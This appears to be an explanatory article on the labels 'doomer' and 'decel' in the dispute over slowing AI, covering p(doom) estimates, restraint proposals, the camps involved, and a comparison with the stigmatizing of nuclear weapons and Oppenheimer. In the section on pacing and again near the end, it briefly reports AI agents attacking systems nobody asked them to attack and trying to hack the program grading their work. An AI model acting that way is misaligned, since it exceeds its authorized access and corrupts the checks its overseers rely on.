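# "Doomer" and "decel": labels and charges against people who want AI slowed

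## The dispute over slowing AI and who takes part in it

Since 2023, researchers, company heads, investors and politicians have argued over whether and how to slow the development of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Opponents of a slowdown call its supporters "doomers", for expecting catastrophe, or "decels", short for "decelerationists". They also accuse some of them of seeking rules that would shield big AI companies from competition. President Donald Trump has called the alarm a hoax. The people given these labels want very different things, from AI companies publishing their safety tests to a worldwide ban.

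Most of the worry concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in almost every field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, treats superintelligence as still to come. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published the same day, Dario Amodei (2026) wrote that AI is already passing human ability in one domain after another. Since September 2026, the US government's preferred name for AI in general has been "Super Intelligence", or SI, so in an official US document the term may refer to an ordinary chatbot.

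An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some equally permanent disaster, such as people losing control of their future for good. The fear about superintelligence is that nobody could reliably correct or switch off a system that outthinks its makers if its aims differed from theirs. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *AI leaders beg* that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI think even a perfectly aligned AI, one whose aims match what people want, might be beyond human control if it were far enough beyond human understanding. This danger is usually raised alongside others. Semafor reported that Amodei, in an essay of January 2026, listed three routes to disaster: AI seizing power by itself, autocratic states using AI for repression, and individuals making bioweapons. In the same essay, he warned against "doomerism".

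People in the field use the term p(doom) for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. The term began as shorthand among users of the online forum LessWrong, apparently in 2009, and spread in 2023 after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. Estimates range from zero, given by the investor Marc Andreessen, to more than 95 percent, given by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Amodei has put it between 10 and 25 percent. When the research project AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 14.4 percent, so a minority with very high estimates pulled the average up.

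These figures are hard to compare. One person means extinction, while another includes any permanent loss of human power. Some count only the next hundred years. Some assume that superintelligence arrives, while others factor in the chance that it never does. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for work behind modern AI, has put the risk above 50 percent on his own reading and at 10 to 20 percent all things considered. A high estimate also doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Amodei builds frontier AI despite his own estimate because he thinks the size of the risk depends on how people build it.

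### Two texts of 2023

The public argument took shape around two short documents. The earlier was *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then the leading model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key actor, and they said governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, the labs and outside experts would write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce. The signatories said they were not asking for a halt to AI development in general. The letter is dated 22 March 2023 and has 31,810 signatures. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, signed on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua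 Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

The labs went on training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that the idea made little sense to him at the time because nobody could have said what to do with the extra months. He argues that models in 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone seriously or to act coherently in the world, and that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The objection is fair as applied to laboratory research, but it is weaker against the other half of the letter, which listed tasks for governments (a regulator for AI, tracking of large computing clusters, liability for harm) that did not depend on how capable the models were.

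The second document, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, was a single sentence declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The Center, a nonprofit research organization, published it on 30 May 2023 with more than 300 names, as Fortune (2023) reported. It kept the text short to make it easier for people to voice their most severe worries and to let experts see how many others shared them. As a result, the statement endorsed no policy. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did the heads of the three leading AI companies (Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic), and the people warning of extinction have included people building the technology ever since.

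### Proposals for restraint, from the mildest to the strictest

"Restraint" here means any proposal to slow, limit, condition or stop the development of the most capable AI. The mildest kind lets companies build what they like but requires them to assess a model's risks, test it, and show the results to the public or an outside auditor. A good deal of existing American law resembles this. By December 2025 US states had passed more than 100 AI laws, most of which either target deepfakes or require some transparency about how models operate, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025).

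Under licensing, a developer would need permission before training or releasing a powerful model. The Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, supported the idea in an October 2023 joint letter, *AI Licensing for a Better Future*. Amodei made a similar suggestion in 2026, that government should be able to block training or releases.

The newest term, pacing, means deliberately slowing frontier development, by law or by agreement, without halting it, so that safety work can catch up. Amodei came to support pacing in September 2026 and gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and progress that summer had been drastically faster. The second was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program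 grading their work. OpenAI's version of pacing would require labs to prove their safeguards before taking superintelligence past agreed thresholds of capability relative to people.

A pause stops the training of the most capable systems for a fixed time or until some condition holds. The 2023 letter is the best-known call for one, but the idea has supporters far from the AI labs. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, wants the labs to pause their pursuit of superintelligence until people understand the risks better. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could be built safely.

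The strictest proposal is a ban on developing superintelligence, which the 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures under it. The ban would be lifted only with strong public support and after broad scientific consensus that the work can proceed safely and controllably. These conditions are steep, and the statement does not define how anyone would establish that they hold.

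People who use these labels tend to ignore how much their targets' positions differ. Amodei opposes even a pause, yet he complains that Anthropic's support for regulation has drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

### The camps

Researchers and campaigners who warn of extinction form the core of one camp. That camp includes Hinton, Bengio, Yudkowsky and the two nonprofits behind the 2023 texts.

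The frontier companies, the few that build the most capable models, warn about AI's dangers while building it, and they also lobby on its regulation. Michigan Public reported that OpenAI and Google spent months in 2025 pressing for a federal measure against state AI laws, on the same side as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. They argued that a patchwork of state rules could hamper the industry and help China.

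Accelerationists think companies should develop AI as fast as possible, with few or no limits. They include some prominent venture investors and an online movement called effective accelerationism, or e/acc. They believe that AI will save lives and that society owes it to future generations to develop the technology quickly.

Trump's second administration has mostly resisted binding rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considers onerous. But the White House also hosted a voluntary safety accord among the labs in September 2026, so the administration has not sided entirely with the accelerationists. Trump's own movement is also split, as Bannon's opposition shows.

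Critics on the left doubt claims that AI could cause human extinction and distrust the companies that make them. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a bundle of ideologies common in AI circles, including transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, which they find deeply troubling. A column in the British magazine Prospect drew on their work to argue that both doomers and accelerationists neglect harms already under way, such as biased systems in criminal justice and welfare. Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change the incentives, but he does not want Amodei or the industry in charge of that regulation.

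### Five people and their interests

David Sacks, a venture capitalist, is the best-placed opponent of restraint. Trump chose him as White House "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. His formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, according to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter for biologists. On 26 March 2026 he said he was leaving the post because special government employees may work only 130 days in a year, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology with Michael Kratsios, another Trump official. In September 2026, CBS News still described him as Trump's top adviser on AI in the headline of *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, but by the 22nd of that month Trump had a new AI adviser, the subject of Gold (2026), *New Trump AI adviser won't fix industry's problems*.

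Sacks argues that the United States leads China in AI by only six to nine months and could lose that lead by overregulating (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*). He told CBS News that the alarm over AI was "becoming a panic".

Sacks has a financial stake in the AI industry. He co-founded the investment firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and is still a partner. In December 2025 he and the firm held more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, under ethics waivers that Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called a sham. Michigan Public reported Sacks's reply that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of holdings at a loss to himself and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. "Ties to AI" is a loose category, and it is hard to tell from the count alone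 how much any particular rule would cost him. Hashim (2026) reports in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* that two Craft executives are directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI regulation. Craft replied that it neither funds the group nor takes part in it, and that its employees may sit on nonprofit boards in a personal capacity.

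Marc Andreessen became known in the 1990s for the web browsers Mosaic and Netscape and is now a general partner of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in technology start-ups, including AI companies. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023 is the accelerationists' best-known text. He and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, sit on the council that Sacks co-chairs. Most of its first 13 members are current or former heads of technology companies, and only one is a university scientist (Taylor, 2026, *White House Announces PCAST Members*). Huang has the most direct interest, because Nvidia sells the chips on which AI companies train and run many of their largest models, so a limit on training would probably limit its sales. Hashim counts Huang among the sceptics of AI regulation.

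Dario Amodei, a biologist by training, moved into AI in 2014 and later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He is its chief executive. Karpf points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors of a potential market of $30 trillion, and he thinks it is currently winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei writes that being in the lead gives Anthropic more power to pull competitors towards safer habits, but he concedes that it also accelerates the whole field. A general slowdown would cost the company revenue but might slow its rivals too, and Amodei's critics and defenders disagree about which effect matters more.

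Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has studied the dangers of superintelligence since long before the large AI companies existed. He co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and argues for a worldwide stop to the race to superintelligence. He runs no AI company, and the closest thing he has to a business interest is income from the book and donations to the institute.

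### Chronology

- **22 March 2023:** The Future of Life Institute publishes its letter calling for a six-month pause.
- **30 May 2023:** The Center for AI Safety publishes its one-sentence statement on extinction.
- **November 2023:** OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman, who returns as chief executive within days.
- **December 2024:** Trump picks David Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency.
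- **22 September 2025:** The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban (the date is the Future of Life Institute's own).
- **11 December 2025:** Trump signs the order against state AI laws.
- **26 March 2026:** Sacks announces that he is leaving the White House post to co-chair the science and technology council.
- **12 September 2026:** Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman agrees within hours.
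- **16 September 2026:** Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports Sacks's suggestion that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was "orchestrated".
- **29 September 2026:** The leading labs sign a voluntary accord at the White House.
- **30 November 2026:** Amodei and OpenAI publish proposals for limits, and Hassabis backs British Prime Minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact on human control of AI.

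## What makes a label a stigma, tested on the nuclear case

A word like "doomer" can be rude without doing its target much harm, and can do harm even when it is accurate. Sociologists call the more damaging kind of disgrace stigma, after the Greek word for signs cut or burned into the bodies of slaves, criminals and traitors. Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) gave the term its modern meaning of a "deeply discrediting" attribute that reduces its bearer, in other people's minds, from a whole person to a tainted one.

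Goffman added that no attribute does this by itself, because the effect depends on what the people present expect. His example is a professional criminal who looked over his shoulder before entering a public library, to make sure nobody he knew saw him. A middle-class boy would have walked straight in. Beliefs about AI probably work similarly. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent will surprise nobody at a safety institute, but might regret mentioning that estimate at a venture capital firm.

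Goffman listed radical political behaviour, along with imprisonment and addiction, among the things from which people infer a blemished character. If "doomer" is a stigma, it belongs in that group. He also noticed that people who see one defect tend to assume others, for example by shouting at blind people as if they were also deaf.

Later researchers used the word loosely, for anything from a stereotype to a lost job. Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, tightened it by requiring five things to occur together:

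1. People pick out a difference and give it a label.
2. They connect the label to undesirable characteristics, which form a stereotype.
3. They separate "us" from "them".
4. The labelled people lose status and suffer discrimination, and their lives go worse as a result.
5. The people doing the labelling have enough social, economic or political power to make the other four happen.

The third part often shows in grammar. Link and Phelan observe that people say someone *has* cancer but *is* a schizophrenic. The nouns "doomer" and "decel" likewise turn an opinion about AI into a type of person.

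A 1987 experiment by Link and colleagues shows how the first two parts connect. They described a person to respondents, calling that person a former mental patient in a random half of cases and a former back-pain patient in the other half. They also asked how dangerous respondents thought mental patients were in general. That belief strongly predicted whether respondents rejected the former mental patient, but it had no bearing on how they reacted to the former back-pain patient. The label led to rejection through a belief that respondents already held. Researchers have since run experiments with labels from the AI dispute, but those measure opinion and votes.

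### Insults, criticisms and true accusations

Stigma differs from insult in that it requires power. Link and Phelan imagine patients in a psychiatric programme who call certain staff "pill pushers", decide that pill pushers are cold and arrogant, joke about them and avoid them. The patients have labelled and stereotyped these staff, set them apart and treated them worse. But the staff keep their jobs, salaries and authority over the patients, so they don't become a stigmatized group. Without the requirement of power, Link and Phelan point out, the term would also cover lawyers, politicians and Wall Street investors. By the same reasoning, an anonymous account that posts "decel" under a researcher's article has insulted the researcher, but the word is more serious when it comes from an official who awards research contracts.

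Unlike a stigma, a criticism is aimed at a particular claim. If someone objects that a 20 percent estimate of catastrophe rests on no data, the person who made the estimate can produce data, revise the number or concede. Whatever happens, that person can take part in the next argument on the same terms as before. A stigma leads people to take everything the person says less seriously, including on matters the critic never raised.

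An accusation can be both true and stigmatizing. Link and Phelan prefer "label" to "attribute" or "mark" because it leaves open whether the description is valid, and they mention the women whom others falsely labelled witches. A true accusation still stigmatizes when the penalty extends beyond the proven fault to the person's whole character, or to people who merely agree with them. Each charge in the AI dispute should therefore be judged both on whether it is correct and on what it does to the person accused. A charge of self-interest might be well founded against an AI company but unfair to an academic who supports the same bill.

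### Stigma on people and stigma on an act

Goffman, like Link and Phelan, wrote about stigmatized people, but a society can also stigmatize an act, so that anyone who does it, or openly plans to, loses standing. A taboo is an extreme case. In the dispute over AI, one stigma could attach to people who advocate restraint and another to the act of building superintelligence. Different people can attach these stigmas for different reasons, so there are four possible states: both stigmas, only the first, only the second, or neither.

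| Advocates of restraint | Building superintelligence | What it would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Stigmatized | Respectable | Researchers hide their worries to protect their careers, while companies advertise superintelligence as their goal |
| Respectable | Stigmatized | Officials call for limits at no cost to themselves, while companies deny that they are trying to build it |
| Stigmatized | Stigmatized | Most people find the project repugnant and also think its opponents are cranks or foreign dupes |
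| Respectable | Respectable | Both sides argue in the open and neither pays for it |

The lines between these states are blurry because Link and Phelan treat stigma as a matter of degree. The third row is easy to overlook if one assumes that advocates of restraint must lose standing for the project to gain it. The history of nuclear weapons is a good test of that assumption.

### How nuclear weapons became stigmatized

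In 1945 the atomic bomb carried no special stigma. About 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of its use on Japan, and the US Air Force planned to drop it on enemy cities in any future war much as it had dropped ordinary bombs. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald (2005) set out to explain how the weapon became almost unusable. She uses the term "nuclear taboo" for a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since Nagasaki.

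The process began with decisions that set atomic weapons apart from other arms. President Harry Truman refused to give the military custody of the bombs and in 1946 put them under a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined a new category, "weapons of mass destruction", which grouped atomic weapons with lethal chemical and biological ones and separated them from "conventional" arms. The grouping mattered because armies had used poison gas in the First World War and then largely avoided it in the Second. American officials saw the risk of this comparison early. Tannenwald describes a sustained War Department effort after Hiroshima to play down the evidence of radiation sickness.

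A mass movement against the bomb then grew. In 1950 about 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban it, a campaign started by the communist-led World Peace Council. By July 1953 scientists had found strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests, in animal bones and milk products. After a large American hydrogen-bomb test in 1954, protest spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan. Campaigners persuaded people to see the bomb as a poison as well as an explosive. In the mid-1950s American polls began to show majorities against using nuclear weapons first, well before most leaders took the idea seriously.

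The US government fought this. In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the country must somehow "remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. Later that month the administration adopted a policy of treating them as available for use like other munitions, and for about five years Dulles argued in speeches and articles that the distinction between nuclear and conventional weapons was false. By May 1957 he had conceded in private that world opinion would not accept the general use of nuclear weapons in local wars. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union suspended testing in 1958 and banned atmospheric tests in 1963. Robert McNamara and Dean Rusk, who ran the Pentagon and the State Department in the 1960s, said in effect that they would never advise a president to use nuclear weapons first.

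Tannenwald credits several causes besides the campaigners. The Soviet Union wanted to discredit weapons in which the United States was ahead. Truman had personal scruples after Hiroshima. Each crisis that passed without a nuclear strike made a later strike harder to justify, and from the 1960s the stalemate between the superpowers pushed both towards arms control. She also allows for luck, and says the taboo might never have formed if Dwight Eisenhower had been president before Truman.

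Scott Sagan, another political scientist, doubts that it is a taboo. He thinks leaders held back mostly out of prudence, because they feared setting a precedent that others would follow, and he calls it a "tradition of nonuse". Survey experiments that he and Benjamin Valentino published in 2017 support his view. Most of the Americans they asked would have approved a nuclear strike on Iranian civilians to save 20,000 American soldiers. Tannenwald's best evidence against him is the testimony of people who opposed the taboo, such as Dulles, who wanted it gone and so had no reason to invent it. His words show that leaders felt constrained by other people's revulsion, which is enough for a stigma to work. They don't prove that American leaders shared that revulsion, and Tannenwald says plainly that he and Eisenhower did not.

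### Oppenheimer and the hydrogen bomb

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory at Los Alamos that built the first atomic bombs. After the war he chaired the committee of scientists that advised the Atomic Energy Commission. In October 1949, weeks after the United States learned of the first Soviet atomic test, the Commission asked the committee whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, a weapon with perhaps hundreds of times the force of existing bombs.

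In its report of 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against a high-priority programme to build the super bomb. None of the eight members present would endorse one, but they split on how firmly the United States should renounce the weapon. Six, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it and wrote that a super bomb "should never be produced". The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "necessarily an evil thing" but wanted the United States to invite other nations into a joint pledge. The six also answered the objection that the Soviets might build one anyway, writing that an American programme would not deter them and that the existing stock of atomic bombs was enough for retaliation.

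Calling these men opponents of nuclear weapons would have been unfair, because the same report recommended more work on atomic weapons for battlefield use, the kind that Dulles later tried to make respectable.

Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Herbert York, a physicist who had run a weapons laboratory, later judged in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee's opposition had been basically correct. Almost four years after Truman's decision, on 23 December 1953, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance and sent him a list of allegations, some of them about the hydrogen bomb. A three-man board under Gordon Gray heard the case in April and May 1954 and recommended, two to one, against restoring the clearance. On 29 June the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) agreed by four votes to one, with Lewis Strauss, Thomas Murray, Eugene Zuckert and Joseph Campbell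 in the majority and Henry Smyth dissenting.

Whether they punished him for his advice is still open to argument. In their majority opinion for the Atomic Energy Commission, Strauss, Zuckert and Campbell wrote that he had been entitled to his view in 1949 and that neither they nor the Gray board had attached importance to it. They based the decision on his character and associations, and they had real evidence to cite. Oppenheimer admitted under oath that in 1943 he had told an army security officer a made-up story about a Soviet approach to him through a friend, Haakon Chevalier. He had also kept seeing Chevalier, most recently in Paris in December 1953.

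The disclaimer about the Gray board is hard to accept. According to Time's *A Matter of Character*, the board found Oppenheimer's conduct over the hydrogen bomb "sufficiently disturbing to raise a doubt" and worried that he had gone beyond the role of a scientific adviser and used his influence in matters where his convictions were not purely technical. His questioners also asked him about the 1949 report. In the exchange printed in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he conceded that the text he had signed opposed the whole programme, not just a crash version, though he said the committee had made clear at the time that its opposition could not be permanent and unqualified.

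Smyth (1954), dissenting in *Decision and Opinions of the United States Atomic Energy Commission*, called the hydrogen-bomb allegations the most important in the original letter and found no evidence for them. He thought Oppenheimer's lie about Chevalier was inexcusable but the rest of the case was weak. He also pointed out that responsible officials had known about Oppenheimer's left-wing friends for years and had not thought him unfit to serve. The majority replied that the hearings had turned up significant new information. Even so, the government probably would not have opened the case in 1953 without the quarrel over the hydrogen bomb. The Chevalier affair made the charge partly true, but the verdict went well beyond what that affair showed, since nobody had found that Oppenheimer ever gave away a secret.

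The label "security risk" was backed by government power and brought a heavy penalty, but many people outside the government refused to adopt it. Jaeggli (2022), in *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*, counts 494 staff at Los Alamos who signed a petition on Oppenheimer's behalf. The council of the American Physical Society objected that the chief new charges arose from advice he had given on request. Aftergood (2006), in *FAS Statement on Personnel Security (1954)*, describes the shock among scientists, who could reasonably wonder whether any of them was safe if Oppenheimer was not. Even Murray, who had voted against him, wrote in an opinion released by the Atomic Energy Commission that sincere moral opposition to a government policy does not necessarily make someone a security risk. Oppenheimer died in 1967, and in December 2022 the US energy secretary, Jennifer Granholm,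 vacated the decision against him because the process had been flawed.

### SANE and the charge of infiltration

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) campaigned from 1957 for an end to nuclear testing. In May 1960, around the time of a large SANE rally at Madison Square Garden, Senator Thomas Dodd charged that communists had infiltrated the group. Dodd was a senior member of the Senate's internal security subcommittee, which could summon witnesses and question them about their politics.

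SANE gave way on membership. Norman Cousins, one of its leaders, removed an organizer of the rally who would not say whether he had been a communist, and the national board then barred communists from joining. Some local chapters and prominent supporters left in protest. The charge had some basis, since a communist-led body had started the Stockholm petition ten years earlier and the Soviet Union did gain from agitation against American weapons. But it poorly described a group whose supporters were mostly liberals and pacifists. SANE never dropped its demand for a test ban, and it got most of what it wanted three years later, when the treaty of 1963 ended American, British and Soviet tests everywhere except underground.

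### Penalties and aversion at the same time

The order of events does not fit the see-saw. Dulles was complaining about a taboo in October 1953, two months before the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's clearance. Eisenhower's government yielded to public opinion on testing in 1958, and Dodd targeted SANE in 1960. For most of the 1950s, the United States was in the third row of the table because officials penalized advocates of restraint while what those advocates feared became steadily harder to defend. By the mid-1960s it had moved towards the second row, with the secretaries of defense and state privately holding a position close to the campaigners'.

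Penalties on advocates do not reliably predict how the argument will end, though they may have slowed this one. If the security hearings had not happened and Oppenheimer had remained a government adviser, the government might have signed a test ban sooner, but there is no way to test this. The case also has a selection problem, because people remember the nuclear campaigners partly for having succeeded. They are less likely to cite movements that disappeared after their members faced similar penalties.

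People who ask a government for restraint can also lose without being stigmatized. Oppenheimer's committee lost in January 1950 through an ordinary presidential decision, while its members were still in good standing. A lost vote on an AI bill is therefore weak evidence of stigma.

### Limits of the parallel with AI

The nuclear case differs most from the AI case in what the taboo forbids. Tannenwald's taboo covers the first use of nuclear weapons but not building or owning them, and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty of 1968 lets five states keep theirs pending a disarmament that has not happened. Most people who fear superintelligence think the danger starts once it exists, whatever its owners intend to do with it, so they need a stigma on building it. The nearest nuclear equivalent is the committee's 1949 plea that nobody build the hydrogen bomb, which failed. Read this way, the nuclear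 record is much less encouraging for advocates of restraint than the taboo alone suggests.

Nuclear campaigners also had better evidence to show people. Hiroshima had happened, and anyone with the right equipment could measure fallout in milk. The case against superintelligence rests mainly on argument about a system that, by most accounts, nobody has built yet. Incidents such as the swarm of AI agents that attacked outside computer systems in 2026 may become the kind of evidence that fallout was, but so far they have hurt far fewer people than the bomb did.

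The bomb's opponents also had powerful supporters. The Soviet Union promoted a ban for its own reasons, and from 1961 a majority of non-aligned states in the UN General Assembly repeatedly passed resolutions against nuclear use. This support helped the campaigners, but it also made the charge of communist sympathies believable. No superpower presses the case for AI restraint in the same way. Advocates of restraint also face an industry whose products people use every day and like, whereas no company sold hydrogen bombs to the public.

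Oppenheimer is an awkward stand-in for an AI researcher. His lie to a security officer would have been a problem for any official, whatever he thought about the hydrogen bomb. He was also hurt by losing his government clearance, which has no exact equivalent for people who work at private AI companies or universities. They are more exposed to employers and funders, who can apply pressure without holding a hearing or publishing their reasons.

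### Four tests

Four questions follow from the sociology and the nuclear record. They apply first to people who advocate restraint, and equally well to the companies trying to build superintelligence.

1. **Who uses the label?** Link and Phelan ask whether the labellers can get a stereotype widely accepted and whether they control access to things like jobs. A senator with subpoena power and a commission that grants clearances could do a lot of this. A popular account on social media can spread a word but can't fire anyone.

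2. **Do outsiders adopt it?** The people to watch have no stake in the fight, such as reporters, judges, professional societies and ordinary voters. Oppenheimer's label largely failed here, at least among scientists. Repeating a word in order to report on it or to reject it doesn't count as adopting it, and some targets use such words about themselves as a joke.

3. **Does it bring penalties?** These include lost jobs, funding, appointments and access, as well as investigations. Link and Phelan warn against looking at a single outcome, and they note that status loss often works through small things, such as who gets interrupted in a meeting, which leave no record. An absence of famous cases is therefore weak evidence of safety. On the other side, a person may lose a job for some other reason, and the penalty counts only if something ties it to the label or the position.

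4. **Do its targets hide or disown the position?** Goffman distinguishes people whose stigma others already know about from people who could still conceal it. The second group has a reason to keep quiet, and Link and Phelan describe people who avoid contact because they expect rejection, before anyone has rejected them. Disowning a word is cheap. Amodei warns against "doomerism" and still publishes his fears about AI. SANE, likewise, expelled communists and kept its demand. Dropping the demand would have been much stronger evidence of stigma.

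The balance has tipped against restraint if the third and fourth tests both go against its advocates and the builders of superintelligence face nothing comparable. Several employers, funders or government bodies would have to be penalizing people for the position, and many of those who hold it would have to be concealing or abandoning it. A single sacking or presidential speech isn't enough. The first two tests matter as early signs because powerful users and willing outsiders turn an insult into something more serious, but a label can pass both and remain mostly talk.

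If the builders also face similar penalties and hide their aim, both sides carry a stigma and the balance has not tipped. If only the builders do, it has tipped towards restraint. May 2023 is a natural point of comparison because the heads of the three leading AI companies signed a public statement that month saying AI might cause human extinction. If the balance has tipped against restraint since then, people in similar positions should now be refusing to say such things in public while still believing them.

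## "Doomer": its meanings, its spread and the dispute over its use

"Doomer" is older than the dispute over AI, and some of the first people it described called themselves doomers. By 2008 people were using the word on internet forums about peak oil, whose members expected oil production to fail and society to collapse. They disagreed about how to respond. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer, urged readers of his website to change their diet, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger who wrote survival advice, told fellow doomers to stay positive, while others were resigned to collapse.

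In 2018 users of the message board 4chan were mocking groups of people with cartoon characters whose names ended in "-oomer", after "boomer". That September they added the Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying, usually drawn with a dark beanie and a cigarette. A year later the word reached a wider public through the debate about climate change, after the novelist Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people could no longer avert catastrophe. The climate scientist Michael Mann attacked "doomist" writing because he thought it would lead to the same inaction as denying the problem.

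Mann objected to doomers because they discouraged action, whereas critics usually think AI doomers provoke too much of it by frightening officials into making new laws.

The term p(doom) probably helped "doomer" to spread, and by 2023 people were using the word in two ways. On Twitter it was mostly an insult. In Berkeley, where many AI safety organizations are based, people at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the research centre Constellation used it as shorthand for a set of views, often without hostility. When OpenAI's board removed Altman that November, journalists had to explain the word to general readers. In the culture magazine Dazed, *Doomer vs Accelerationist* (Waite, 2023) defined a doomer as someone with a high p(doom), who often wanted AI development slowed or paused, so the definition already combined a forecast with a policy.

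### Plausible, likely or inevitable

AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, part of a public guide by specialists and volunteers, separates three views that can earn someone the label:

- **Plausible:** extinction from AI is likely enough to justify giving something up to prevent it. Many AI researchers and company heads hold this view, and the one-sentence statement of May 2023 expresses it.
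- **Likely:** extinction will probably happen, but it is still worth trying to avoid. Yudkowsky and his institute are the best-known examples.
- **Inevitable:** nothing can prevent extinction, so there is no point in trying. This is a common meaning in arguments about climate, but few people think this way about AI.

Confusion starts when someone argues against one of these views and applies the argument to people who hold another. For example, the argument that despair helps nobody is a fair reply to a fatalist, but it does not apply to Bengio, who signs open letters asking for rules.

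Journalists and executives have stretched the word further. Fortune (2026), in an article about Sacks, described the doomer mindset as the belief that unconstrained AI will eventually be a net negative for humanity, which would cover someone worried mainly about fraud and unemployment. Axios (2026) reported a July interview in which Huang, in consecutive sentences, dismissed as "complete nonsense" the idea that AI will end humanity and the idea that it will destroy half of American jobs. An economist could expect those job losses without having considered whether AI will end humanity.

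Rob Bensinger, a longtime colleague of Yudkowsky, proposed more exact names based on p(doom), but none has caught on. People below 2 percent would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2 to 20 percent "AGI-wary", those from 20 to 80 percent "AGI-alarmed" and anyone higher "AGI-grim". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most kinds of thinking. The median researcher in the 2023 survey, at 5 percent, would be AGI-wary, and Yudkowsky would be AGI-grim. Amodei's range of 10 to 25 percent overlaps both AGI-wary and AGI-alarmed.

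### Forecast and policy

Bensinger also suggested separate terms for what people want done about AGI. AISafety.info points out that "doomer" tends to merge that question with the forecast. Emmett Shear's views show why the two should be kept apart. Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, ran OpenAI for about three days in November 2023 while Altman was out. That August, in a post that Waite quotes, he had called himself a doomer but "basically e/acc" about everything other than efforts to create human-level AI. The label "decel" would therefore have fit only his view of human-level AI.

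Yudkowsky doesn't fit the caricature of the doomer as a fatalist. He expects catastrophe but campaigns to prevent it, which suggests he thinks it can still be avoided.

The heads of AI companies are harder to classify. Amodei's estimate makes him a doomer in the "plausible" sense, but his company builds frontier models and he criticizes other people for "doomerism". A listener can't tell from the word alone whether it refers to someone who wants to stop AI or someone who sells it.

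Huang is an example of the opposite mismatch, since he rejects the forecast but supports some restraint. He told the podcaster Ezra Klein in September 2026 that labs should not ship products they cannot control. He added that if labs say there is no way to contain their experiments, they will have to shut down, which would be a severe restraint. Dina (2026), in *'Don't ship the product'*, reports that he also backed a milder one, outside safety auditors, which was among the requests in a letter signed by more than 1,300 lab employees.

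### Ruby's case against the word

In 2023 a LessWrong member who writes as Ruby argued for dropping "doomer", mainly addressing people who used it without meaning to mock anyone. Ruby's chief objection was that the noun turns a belief into an identity. In Ruby's view, people who think catastrophe is likely can change their minds as the evidence changes, but calling them Doomers divides people into opposing tribes of Doomers and not-Doomers. Ruby also objected that the word came mostly from outsiders, often as an insult, and that it was ambiguous. Ruby had assumed it meant someone with a p(doom) above about 80 percent, but found that a few people at a party understood it differently.

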